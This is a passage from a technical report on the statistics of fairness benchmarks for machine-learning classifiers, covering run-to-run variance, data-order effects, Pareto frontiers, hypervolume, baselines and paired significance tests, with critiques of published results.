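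The upward bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With a standard error of 5.4 points, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 6.0 on average, and a true gap of 10 as 10.1. The bias therefore affects successful debiasing methods most. A method that has removed the gap appears several points from zero on the plot, while an ordinary model with a large gap appears close to its true position. Two methods with true gaps of 0 and 2 points may look almost the same.

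Averaging the absolute gaps over more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Averaging the signed differences over several test sets and taking the absolute value at the end reduces the bias, but it can hide real unfairness. If one training run favours men by 5 points and the next favours women by 5, the signed average is zero, although either model would treat people unequally if deployed. Reporting the spread of the signed differences alongside their average shows when gaps in opposite directions have cancelled out.

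The bias also grows with the number of groups. If the groups are the same size and the classifier treats them identically, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is 1.8 times as large with four groups as with two.

### The order of the training data

The test rows also changed across Han and colleagues' ten runs, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from training. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) kept the same split in every run, so any difference between runs had to come from training.

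Their main experiment used the 2018 ACSIncome data for California, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs and measured the mean of the differences in true and false positive rates. They did this 50 times under each of three conditions:

- with new initial weights and a new data order in each run
- with new initial weights but the same data order
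- with a new data order but the same initial weights.

The gap varied about as widely when only the data order changed as when both the data order and the initial weights changed. It varied much less when only the initial weights changed. The F1 score varied much less than the gap.

Ganesh and colleagues also followed the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after accuracy had settled. In runs with the same data order but different initial weights, the gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The average correlation between runs with the same initial weights but different data orders was 0.04.

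| Setting | Correlation with the same data order | Correlation with the same initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA (photographs, predicting a smile) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity gap | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ACSIncome, larger network | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The gap also changed a great deal from one epoch to the next within a single run. Training for 3,000 epochs, ten times the usual length, did not stabilize it.

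Ganesh and colleagues attribute the variation to unstable predictions for the smallest group, which in these data is high-income women. After epoch 100, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other combination of sex and income. Each batch adjusts the network to fit the examples in it, so when the latest batches happen to contain few high-income women, the network's predictions for them can change with little effect on overall accuracy.

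To test how quickly this happens, they trained 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs on the same sequence of batches. The models' gaps became more alike with more shared batches and were close together after one epoch (1,070 batches). A model's gap therefore depended mostly on the last batches it was trained on.

This makes the gap easy to manipulate. Ganesh and colleagues rearranged the data so that the final batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. One epoch of training in this order gave the ordinary network a gap competitive with those from reweighing and an equalized-odds penalty. Reordering the same rows to end with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made the gap larger than the ordinary network's, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. A researcher who reports whichever epoch has the smallest gap may be getting a milder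 version of the same effect by accident.

The variation persisted under debiasing with reweighing, with an equalized-odds penalty, and with FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of groups in each batch.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating how much the fairness gap varies between training runs by recording it at many epochs of one run, instead of training many times. They compared the gaps at the end of 200 runs with those at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference (p = 0.712), though they wrongly describe the p-value as the probability that both sets come from the same distribution. Because a single run uses one data split, this method captures only randomness in training and can't show how the gap would change with other training or test rows.

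The size of the data-order effect probably depends on how training ends. Han and colleagues appear to have used the same California data, since the row counts match exactly, and their summed gap varied by only 0.61 points over ten runs. But they used batches of 4,096 rows where Ganesh and colleagues used 128, and they reduced the learning rate in stages until the last updates were very small, so the last batches could change the predictions only slightly. Han and colleagues found that stopping at a low learning rate gave stable fairness metrics. A comparison of methods should use the same learning-rate schedule for all of them, since a method may look erratic only because its training stopped at a high learning rate.

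### Predictions that depend on the training sample

The group-level gap can stay steady while predictions for individual people change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing rows. They set aside a test set and drew 101 training sets from the remaining rows with replacement, so some rows appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a model on each training set and compared the 101 predictions for each person in the test set. They repeated this for ten train-test splits.

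Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models, chosen at random, agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the prediction for that person depends almost entirely on which model is used. A value below 0.7 means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagree with the majority. The formula doesn't use the true label, so every model can misclassify a person whose self-consistency is 1.

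With random forests, about half of the people in the COMPAS test sets had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. Adult was more stable, with most people above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women.

The type of model makes a large difference. On COMPAS, the share of people below 0.75 was about 54% with random forests and 63% with single decision trees, but only about 23% with logistic regression. The instability therefore comes partly from training flexible models on a few thousand rows. Choosing logistic regression could remove much of the arbitrariness in decisions on COMPAS, and it also made fewer errors than the average random forest in these experiments (33% compared with about 36%).

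As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose taking a vote of the 101 models and giving no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below a chosen limit, such as 0.75. Because this can leave out more than half of the people, they also tested a version that takes a vote of 101 ensembles, each made of 51 models. The ensembles agree more often, so fewer people are left without a prediction. On COMPAS, this share is about 4% with logistic regression and 11% with random forests.

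### Whether the benchmarks are already nearly fair

Cooper and colleagues conclude from these experiments that most fairness benchmarks, with Adult as one of two exceptions, are close to fair even without debiasing once arbitrariness is accounted for. If this were right, many frontier plots would show methods removing a gap that was mostly noise.

For COMPAS, the evidence is a 1.8 to 3 point difference between white and non-white defendants in what the paper calls the false positive rate. But the figures in its detailed tables can't be false positive rates in the usual sense. For non-white defendants and logistic regression, the tables give a false positive rate of 14.7%, a false negative rate of 18.3% and an overall error rate of 33.0%. The overall error rate should lie between the other two because it is their weighted average, but here it is their sum. The false positive and false negative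 figures must therefore be shares of the whole group, although the paper defines them as shares of actual negatives and actual positives.

The published numbers are enough to correct this. A group's share of actual positives equals its share of positive predictions, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. This gives 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9% for non-white defendants and 38.9% for white defendants, which are plausible base rates for COMPAS. The false positive rates are then 14.7/51.1 = 29% for non-white defendants and 12.6/61.1 = 21% for white defendants, and the false negative rates are 37% and 53%, respectively.

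| COMPAS, by race | People without a prediction | Published differences (false positives, false negatives) | Recomputed difference in false positive rates | Recomputed difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average of single models | 0% | 2.1, 2.4 | 8 | 16 |
| Logistic regression, vote of ensembles | 4% | 1.8, 2.8 | 7 | 18 |
| Logistic regression, vote of single models | 23% | 3.0, 4.0 | 9 | 21 |
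| Random forests, average of single models | 0% | 2.0, 0.9 | 9 | 12 |
| Random forests, vote of ensembles | 11% | 4.5, 2.4 | 13 | 17 |
| Random forests, vote of single models | 54% | 3.2, 3.7 | 10 | 27 |

No row has a difference close to zero. The differences also fit the results of Han and colleagues, whose networks had a gap of about 20 points by race in true positive rates, and therefore in false negative rates.

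On Adult, the correction reverses the direction of one disparity. Random forests miss 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. The published false negative figures are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, but they are shares of everyone in each group, and far fewer women have high incomes.

The claim holds better on the Taiwanese credit-card data. With logistic regression, the recomputed false positive rates are 2.3% for women and 3.3% for men, and the false negative rates are 77% for women and 76% for men. The dataset seems to have little equalized-odds gap to remove, at least with this model and threshold.

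Voting didn't make the COMPAS predictions much fairer either. With random forests, the vote of ensembles reduced errors but widened both differences between the groups, and it left only 11% of people without a prediction. This is probably because an unstable model's predictions are partly random for people near the threshold. Random answers shrink the gap between the groups and lower accuracy, as the constant-classifier example showed for random refusals. Voting removes this randomness, so errors fall and the gap widens.

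Abstention causes a separate problem because it changes who is in the comparison. On Adult, the vote of single random forests gave no prediction for 28% of men and 11% of women. The average error was close to 40% among those left out and 8% among those who received a prediction. The gap among the easier cases isn't the gap for everyone, because someone still has to decide the difficult ones, and those decisions also affect the fairness of the whole system. Plotting such a system beside ordinary classifiers would require either including the decisions made for the people it left out or removing the same people from every method's test set.

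The correction doesn't affect the instability of individual predictions, since self-consistency doesn't use the error rates, or Cooper and colleagues' warning about choosing among a handful of models. They found that group error rates varied widely between single models trained for the same task, so one model, or the best of a few, is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

### Three seeds in recent papers

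Researchers still publish fairness results from very few runs. In *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026) present a program that generates artificial tables for training fairer classifiers. They train a classifier on the artificial data, test it on real data and average the results over three seeds. They measure fairness with the equalized-odds ratio, which is the smaller of two ratios: the lower group true positive rate divided by the higher one, and the same ratio for false positive rates. A value of 1 means the groups have equal rates.

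| Dataset | AUC | Equalized-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.826 ± 0.044 | 0.594 ± 0.187 |
| Bank | 0.689 ± 0.144 | 0.697 ± 0.207 |
| COMPAS | 0.609 ± 0.052 | 0.767 ± 0.131 |

The main result is an average ratio of 0.686 over the three datasets, twice the 0.343 of an earlier fairness-aware generator. The result for each dataset is very uncertain, because it comes from three runs that vary this much. For COMPAS, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.44 to above 1, the highest possible value. It includes the earlier generator's 0.540 and the 0.645 that the paper reports for classifiers trained on the real data. For Adult, the interval covers nearly the whole scale. Three runs are too few to settle this comparison, and the number needed depends on the size of the difference.

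Nagesh and colleagues report that their standard deviations for the two fairness ratios, between 0.11 and 0.24, are well above the 0.005 to 0.07 typical of published methods, and they warn that a single seed could give a very different point on the frontier. They also note under the table of standard deviations that they chose the better of two classifiers, logistic regression or a small network, separately for each metric and seed. The AUC and the fairness ratio from one run may therefore come from different classifiers. If so, the pair isn't an operating point that anyone could deploy.

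The choice of test set adds error that may not show up in the variation across the three seeds. Nagesh and colleagues set aside a tenth of COMPAS for testing, which is about 617 people. Roughly 117 of them would be women, and at the overall rearrest rate about 53 of those women would have a new arrest. The standard error of the difference in true positive rates between women and men would be about 7.6 points, before counting any variation from training.

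Parikh and colleagues used the same three seeds, 42, 123 and 456. To save space, they put the standard deviations in an appendix instead of the main results table. On the Dutch census data, for example, class-conditional invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.03, but the main table alone doesn't show whether that improvement is larger than the variation between seeds.

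## Drawing the frontier and summing it up in a number

The finished runs give a list of classifiers, each with an accuracy and a fairness gap. Turning this list into a frontier takes a few lines of code. It is harder to avoid favoring a method because it was run more often or because it suits the number used to sum up the frontier.

### From a list of runs to a frontier

1. Train each method at every setting and measure accuracy and the gap on validation data.
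2. Sort each method's classifiers by gap, smallest first. If two have the same gap, put the more accurate one first.
3. Go down the list and keep each classifier that is more accurate than all those before it.
4. Measure the kept classifiers once on the test data and plot all of them.

For the five invented classifiers at the start of the report, steps 2 and 3 look like this:

| Classifier | Gap | Accuracy | Highest accuracy before it | Kept |
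|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | 0.80 | none | Yes |
| E | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| B | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.80 | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.84 | No |
| A | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Yes |

As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) points out, running existing debiasing methods gives only a lower bound on the best achievable frontier.

### Straight lines or steps

Many plots join the points with straight lines, which is valid if the system may pick between two classifiers at random for each person. As the earlier examples of mixing showed, the mixture lies on the line between the two classifiers' points, or on the better side of it if the classifiers favour different groups.

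The macro-F1 of a random mixture of two classifiers doesn't generally lie on the straight line between their scores. If the always-"no" classifier decided for a random half of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, macro-F1 would be 0.649, while the midpoint between the two classifiers is 0.597. With other pairs, the mixture falls below the midpoint. Anyone plotting macro-F1 should therefore compute each mixture's score from its confusion-matrix counts.

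If the same application must always get the same answer, only the trained classifiers are available, and the plot should show the frontier as steps. Someone who needs a gap of at most 0.06 must then use D, which is 80% accurate. Mixing D and B at random would meet the same limit with 82.7% accuracy.

Allowing mixtures also makes the set of attainable points convex, which helps with statistical theory. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) gives an estimator for a frontier on the boundary of a convex set. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) covers the case where outcomes are known only for selected people.

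### The best of many runs

Suppose two debiasing methods are equally good, but one is run 10 times and the other 50. Both have a mean measured gap of 20 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 6 points, about the spread on COMPAS by sex. If the gaps are normally distributed, the smallest of 10 is on average about 11 points, and the smallest of 50 is about 6.5. A frontier drawn from single runs would make the method with 50 runs look far better.

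To draw its frontiers, *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* trains a network at each weight on several train-test splits, pools all the networks and keeps those that no other dominates on test data. The stated reason for using several splits is to average out their randomness. But keeping only the non-dominated networks does the opposite, because it favours networks whose test set happened to be easy.

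Most of the bias goes away if the researcher averages accuracy and the gap over all runs at each setting, then applies the frontier algorithm to the averages. For example, if 10 settings have the same true performance and each is run 10 times, the smallest of the 100 single gaps is on average 15 points below the mean, but the smallest of the 10 averages is only about 3 points below it.

However, an average over runs may not match any classifier that was trained. If half the runs predict "no" for everyone (accuracy 0.75, gap 0) and the other half stay close to the ordinary model (accuracy 0.85, gap 0.14), the average is accuracy 0.80 and gap 0.07, which looks like a moderate compromise. Plotting the individual runs faintly behind the averages makes such cases visible.

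A third option is to draw one frontier per seed, reduce each to a number and compare the numbers across seeds. This matches how a user would run one sweep and pick a classifier from it. Within each seed, some settings are still selected because they scored well by chance, which is another reason to give every method an equal search.

Cruz and Hardt set up their comparison so that this bias worked against their own baseline. They plotted the test results of all 1,000 models on each dataset, up to 50 for each competing method, but used validation data to choose the single model to which they applied group-specific thresholds. Any lucky test results among the 1,000 would have helped the competing methods.

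### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area between a frontier and a reference point, which is normally worse than the frontier on both axes. Sort the frontier by gap and write aᵢ and gᵢ for the accuracy and gap of the i-th point, a₀ for the reference accuracy and g_ref for the reference gap. Then

hypervolume = Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) × (g_ref − gᵢ).

Here is the calculation for an invented method X with three points and a reference point at accuracy 0.75 and gap 0.20.

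| Accuracy, gap | Accuracy added | Gap below reference | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.0090 |
| 0.83, 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.0042 |
| 0.85, 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |
| Total | | | 0.0144 |

One lucky run at accuracy 0.83 and gap 0.04 would raise the total by 4%, to 0.0150. Joining the three original points with straight lines instead of steps would raise it to 0.0158, so a comparison has to join the points the same way for every method.

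If every point on one frontier is dominated by some point on another, the second has the larger hypervolume. But a method can have the larger hypervolume and still be worse in the range a particular user cares about.

The reference point can decide which method wins. Let method Y have a single point, with accuracy 0.84 and gap 0.05.

| Reference accuracy, gap | Method X | Method Y | Always "no" (0.75, 0) |
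|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.750 |
| 0.75, 0.20 | 0.0144 | 0.0135 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.10 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0 |

Y's point dominates X's middle point, but X also has one classifier that is more accurate than Y's and another that is fairer. Those extremes count toward X's score under the first two reference points, while the third excludes them and puts Y ahead. The reference point at (0, 1) also makes real differences look tiny, because the always-"no" classifier gets nine-tenths of X's score.

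A sensible reference point combines the accuracy of the constant classifier with the fairness gap of the ordinary model, so both of these models score zero. The experimenter should fix the reference point before seeing the test results and check whether the ranking of methods holds for other reference points.

### Validation frontiers on test data

Some classifiers on the validation frontier are dominated on the test data. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to delete them before computing hypervolume. First, a user choosing by validation results could have picked one of the deleted classifiers, so the remaining frontier looks better than what users would get. Second, a method could raise its score by returning as many classifiers as possible, because deletion would keep only those that perform best on the test data.

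One proposal is to compute two frontiers from the classifiers that a method returns. The optimistic frontier keeps the classifiers that no other returned classifier dominates on test data. The pessimistic frontier keeps those that don't dominate any other. One method is ahead of another if the hypervolume of its pessimistic frontier exceeds that of the other's optimistic frontier.

They tried this on German Credit, with precision and recall as the axes instead of accuracy and fairness. They ran random search over the settings of a random forest and a linear model.

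| Hypervolume | 50 tries | 100 tries | 200 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, validation | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Forest, test, pessimistic | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Forest, test, optimistic | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Linear, validation | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear, test, pessimistic | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| Linear, test, optimistic | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.592 |

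Validation hypervolume can't fall as the search continues, because extra tries can only add to the frontier. On test data, both of the linear model's values dropped when the search went from 200 to 500 tries, and so did the forest's pessimistic value. By the proposed rule, the linear model is ahead after 50 tries, the forest after 200 and neither after 500. The published values also put the forest ahead after 100 tries, although Feurer and colleagues draw no conclusion there. These reversals are not surprising with only 200 people in the test set, but many fairness benchmarks use the same dataset.

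### Accuracy at a limit, distance and area

Hypervolume is hard to explain to anyone who has to choose a classifier, but accuracy at a fixed gap limit is easier. With a limit of 0.05, method X reaches 80% accuracy and method Y reaches 84%. With a limit of 0.04, X still reaches 80%, but Y has no classifier that meets the limit. A small error in one measured gap can therefore reverse the result, and a classifier chosen because its validation gap was just under the limit can easily exceed it on test data. Reporting accuracy at several limits makes the comparison less sensitive to these errors.

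Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *FairLib*, a software library for debiasing experiments, support such limits but by default choose the model with the smallest distance to an ideal point:

distance = √[(1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²].

If fairness is one minus the gap, X's three points, in order of increasing gap, are 0.201, 0.180 and 0.205 from the ideal point, so the middle one is closest. Lowering the ideal accuracy from 1 to 0.86, roughly what the best ordinary model reaches, changes the distances to 0.063, 0.067 and 0.140, which makes the fairest point the closest.

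The formula also implicitly weights error against the gap. At any point, a small change in error affects the distance error/gap times as much as an equal change in the gap. At X's fairest point that ratio is 10, so eliminating the remaining gap of 0.02 would lower the distance only from 0.201 to 0.200.

Distance is measured for a single classifier, so comparing methods requires choosing one classifier to represent each. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) tested how much that choice matters. The task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. Of the four methods in the table, INLP repeatedly removes group information from the text's representation, and the other three are versions of adversarial training. The table gives each chosen model's distance on test data, multiplied by 100, for four of the paper's seven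 selection rules.

| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method wins under one of the rules. A paper that reported only one row could have recommended any of the four.

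Tuning matters as much. *FairLib* reran INLP on a sentiment task with a better search over settings, and INLP's distance improved by 15.9 points over the results in the original INLP paper. The eight debiasing methods that *FairLib* compared on that task differed by only about 4 points.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn avoid choosing a model by computing the area under the whole trade-off curve. DADV scores highest at 44.5, just ahead of A-ADV at 44.0. Yet the two curves cross, and they describe A-ADV as better under most conditions. The total area doesn't show where each method is better, and it includes parts of the curve that no one would use. A partial area, restricted to acceptable accuracy or fairness, solves the second problem if the researcher sets the limits in advance.

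### Fairea's baseline of altered predictions

All of these numbers are ways to compare methods with each other. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead compares each method with a baseline like the random refusals described earlier. To build this baseline, the tool replaces a random 10% of an ordinary model's predictions with the majority class, then 20%, and so on up to 100%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used the tool with 50 trainings of the ordinary model and 50 rounds of random replacement for each, and averaged the results. The tool then places each debiased model in one of five regions:

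- win-win: performance rises and the gap shrinks
- good trade-off: performance falls and the gap shrinks, but the point beats the baseline
- poor trade-off: the same, but the point doesn't beat the baseline
- inverted trade-off: performance rises and the gap grows
- lose-lose: performance falls and the gap grows.

The performance measure has to cover both classes. Recall on the majority class, for example, rises as more predictions switch to that class, so the altered models would improve in both performance and fairness. Accuracy and macro-F1 avoid this.

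Hort, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 debiasing methods, which reduced both accuracy and fairness in 34% of cases and fell short of the baseline in 15%. Few researchers compare their methods with such a baseline. A survey by Hort and colleagues found that 13 of 308 experiments used a random baseline, while 254 compared the debiased model with the original one.

The baseline is easy to beat, though. The invented classifier with an accuracy of 0.824 and a gap of 0.20 could halve its gap, lose up to 5.2 points of accuracy, and still count as a good trade-off. More recent methods usually beat the baseline. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that its method did so in 87.7% of cases, and *MirrorFair* (2024) reports 93%, against 88% for the best earlier method. A point just above the baseline counts the same in these percentages as one far above it.

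A debiasing method that does nothing would also beat the baseline by chance in almost half of its runs, if its accuracy and gap varied independently from run to run by as much as an ordinary network's do on Adult. It would land in the win-win region in a quarter of its runs. In another quarter it would lose a little accuracy and appear a little fairer, and about nine in ten of those runs would count as good trade-offs because the gap varies much more than accuracy.

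Fairea also measures the area between a point and the baseline, which takes distance into account. Where the baseline is straight, this area is a triangle, so doubling a point's distance from the baseline quadruples its score.

### Five seeds on Adult

Sakata and Fukuchi's *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (June 2026) ranks methods mainly by hypervolume. Their method, GFB, trains a network so that adjusting the group-specific thresholds afterwards reduces accuracy less. They compare it with four other methods, at ten settings each over five seeds, measuring unfairness by the demographic parity gap. On Adult, GFB has a mean hypervolume of 0.801. The table shows its lead over each other method.

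| Rival | Rival's hypervolume | Mean lead | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOTO | 0.649 | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| EPO | 0.724 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| FairBiNN | 0.755 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| FairBayes | 0.785 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.031 |

FairBayes, the closest rival, applies the same kind of thresholds to an ordinary network. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that GFB beats it consistently across seeds, because all three quartiles of GFB's lead are positive. But the mean lead, 0.0157, is smaller than the lower quartile, so GFB must have done badly on at least one seed. With five seeds, the quartiles are normally the second, third and fourth values in order, which means the lowest value must be −0.027 or less. FairBayes therefore won on one seed, by about as much as GFB typically won on the others.

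Standard hypervolume ignores dominated points, so a method can score well even if some of its settings give poor results. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an inverted hypervolume. It is measured from the best corner of the plot and grows when a method produces bad points, so lower is better. On Adult, the mean difference between GFB and FairBayes is only −0.0015, with quartiles of −0.0103, −0.0101 and +0.0090. They describe all the quartiles against FairBayes as negative, but the last one is positive, and FairBayes did better on at least two of the five seeds.

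GFB's larger leads, over EPO and YOTO, may be partly due to how the models were chosen. Sakata and Fukuchi chose the GFB and FairBayes models by validation hypervolume, the same measure used to rank the methods, but chose the EPO and YOTO models by validation loss.

They rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 across all methods and seeds, and place the reference point slightly outside that range. Moving it nearer or farther left the ranking of methods unchanged on Adult and altered it only a little on COMPAS. They didn't test reference points inside the range, such as one that excludes unacceptably inaccurate models. The rescaling also makes each method's hypervolume depend on the other methods, since adding one very poor method would widen the range used to rescale them all.

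On COMPAS, GFB's mean lead over FairBayes is larger, at 0.057, but the median is 0.002. A few seeds with leads of about 0.15 account for most of that mean. A table of all five differences would have shown this directly, with only one more column than the mean and quartiles need.

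## Deciding whether a small difference is real

On Adult, GFB beat FairBayes on average over five seeds, but FairBayes won on at least one of them. A statistical test estimates how often two equally good methods would differ by at least this much. The result depends mainly on whether the methods share their data splits and on how many people are in the dataset.

### A paired comparison at a fixed gap limit

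1. Before training, choose the splits, the seeds, the gap limits (such as 0.05) and the one comparison that matters most.
2. In each run, train both methods on the same rows with the same seed. For each method, select the classifier with the highest validation accuracy among those that meet the limit.
3. Measure both selected classifiers once on the same test rows and subtract one accuracy from the other. Do the same with the gaps, since either may exceed the limit on test data.
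4. Report the average difference with a 95% interval.

Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for two methods at the same limit.

| Run | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 0.5 |

A paper would usually report 84.2 ± 0.5 for A and 83.8 ± 0.4 for B, and the overlap would suggest a tie. Treating the columns as unrelated samples gives an interval of −0.3 to 1.1 for the difference. But A beat B by a similar amount in every run, and the five differences give an interval of 0.2 to 0.5. The correction for repeated splits, described below, widens it to 0.1 to 0.6.

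Ganesh and colleagues found that changes in data order caused most of the training variation, so sharing a seed helps most if it gives both methods the same data order. Drawing random numbers for an adversary's starting weights can change the data order for the rest of the run. Giving the data order its own random-number generator prevents this.

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, follow similar steps for models that predict a number. Using 21 datasets and 11 seeds, they set tight, middle and loose limits on unfairness, based on its range on validation data. They fix the limits and select the models before using any test results. A method that exceeds the limit in a run can't win that run. Dropping such runs would make methods that often exceed the limit look better than they are.

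In a separate experiment on 1,994 US communities, they give paired differences over five seeds, scoring each model by its error plus w times its unfairness. At w = 2, their methods FBO and ITD both beat a rival on all five seeds. At w = 10, FBO won on four seeds and ITD lost on all five, so reporting only w = 2 would have missed ITD's reversal. Even five wins out of five is limited evidence, because one of two equally good methods would win on all five seeds in 1 of 16 such experiments on average.

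### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose the runs are independent, each method has n of them, and the standard deviation between runs is s. The 95% interval for the difference in average gaps is

difference ± t × s × √(2/n),

where t is about 2.1 for ten runs each. On COMPAS by sex, where s was 6 points, this gives about ±5.7 points. A method that removes 5 points of the gap could easily appear to have no effect.

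To detect a true difference d in 80% of experiments, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

runs. For a 2-point difference, that is about 142 runs per method on COMPAS and about 39 on Adult, where s was 3.1 points. These numbers are rough because s is itself an estimate. Ten runs determine s² so loosely that the COMPAS figure could be anywhere from 67 to 474.

Pairing the two methods' runs reduces the number of runs needed. If the methods' gaps have equal variance and correlation ρ across runs, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − ρ.

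| | COMPAS, interval from ten runs | COMPAS, runs needed for 2 points | Adult, interval from ten runs | Adult, runs needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | ±5.7 | 142 | ±2.9 | 39 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.5 | ±4.3 | 73 | ±2.2 | 21 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.8 | ±2.7 | 30 | ±1.4 | 10 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.9 | ±1.9 | 16 | ±1.0 | 6 |

The correlation depends on how often the two classifiers disagree, because people who get the same answer from both add nothing to the difference between the classifiers. On COMPAS, where the true positive rate is about 54%, if two classifiers disagree on about 10% of the actual positives, the correlation between their measured differences in true positive rates is about 0.8. At 25% disagreement, it is about 0.5. Pairing therefore helps more when comparing two similar debiasing methods than when comparing a strongly debiased model with the ordinary one.

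In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) use the measured spread between seeds to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and compared its word error rates across demographic groups. One of their measures is the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio would take five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. They warn that estimates from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they take the 94 to mean more runs than anyone will train. When they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the requirement for ethnicity fell from five seeds to one, so a seed count from one experiment doesn't carry over to another.

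The difference between two single runs exceeds the variation between seeds only if it is at least 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2). By this rule, the gaps of two single runs would have to differ by about 17 points on COMPAS and about 9 on Adult.

### Repeated splits are not new data

The calculation so far assumes that every run uses data from new people, but researchers usually split the same table repeatedly. With 80% of the rows used for training, any two training sets share about 80% of their rows, and any two test sets share about 20%. An ordinary t-test doesn't account for this overlap, so its confidence interval keeps narrowing towards zero width as the number of splits grows, even though the extra splits add no new data.

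Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test allows for this. With J splits, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation S of the differences, it uses

t = d̄ / [S × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)],

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The ordinary test has only 1/J under the root. The extra term comes from assuming that results from two splits have a correlation equal to the share of rows in the test set. This is exact for a fixed classifier and random test sets. It is an approximation when each split also trains a new model, and it is too cautious if much of the variation comes from training seeds, since new seeds do give independent draws. On Adult and COMPAS, test-set sampling could explain most of the variation, so the correction should be about right.

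With ten 80/20 splits, the correction makes the interval 1.87 times as wide. For COMPAS at ρ = 0.8, the interval widens from ±2.7 to ±5.1 points. Adding splits narrows it only up to a point, because the extra term stays at 0.25 regardless of the number of splits. The table gives the smallest true difference that unlimited splits would detect with 80% power, assuming ρ = 0.8.

| Dataset, by sex | Smallest detectable difference in gaps |
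|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5.3 points |
| Adult | 2.8 points |
| ACSIncome, California | 0.5 points |

No number of splits of COMPAS or Adult will reliably detect a 2-point difference between methods that disagree this often. The 142 or 30 runs calculated earlier would be enough only if each run used fresh data. Detecting small differences requires a larger dataset rather than more seeds.

The ordinary interval is still useful if you only want to know which method does better on further splits of the same rows. A paper that reports it should state that the interval applies to this dataset and not to new people.

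### What a bootstrap over test rows covers

The bootstrap can give an interval for the difference between two classifiers without retraining either one. The researcher draws rows from the test set with replacement, as many as it contains, and computes the differences in accuracy and gap between the classifiers on those rows. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences in each measure form its interval. Drawing separately within each combination of group and label keeps the small groups at their original size.

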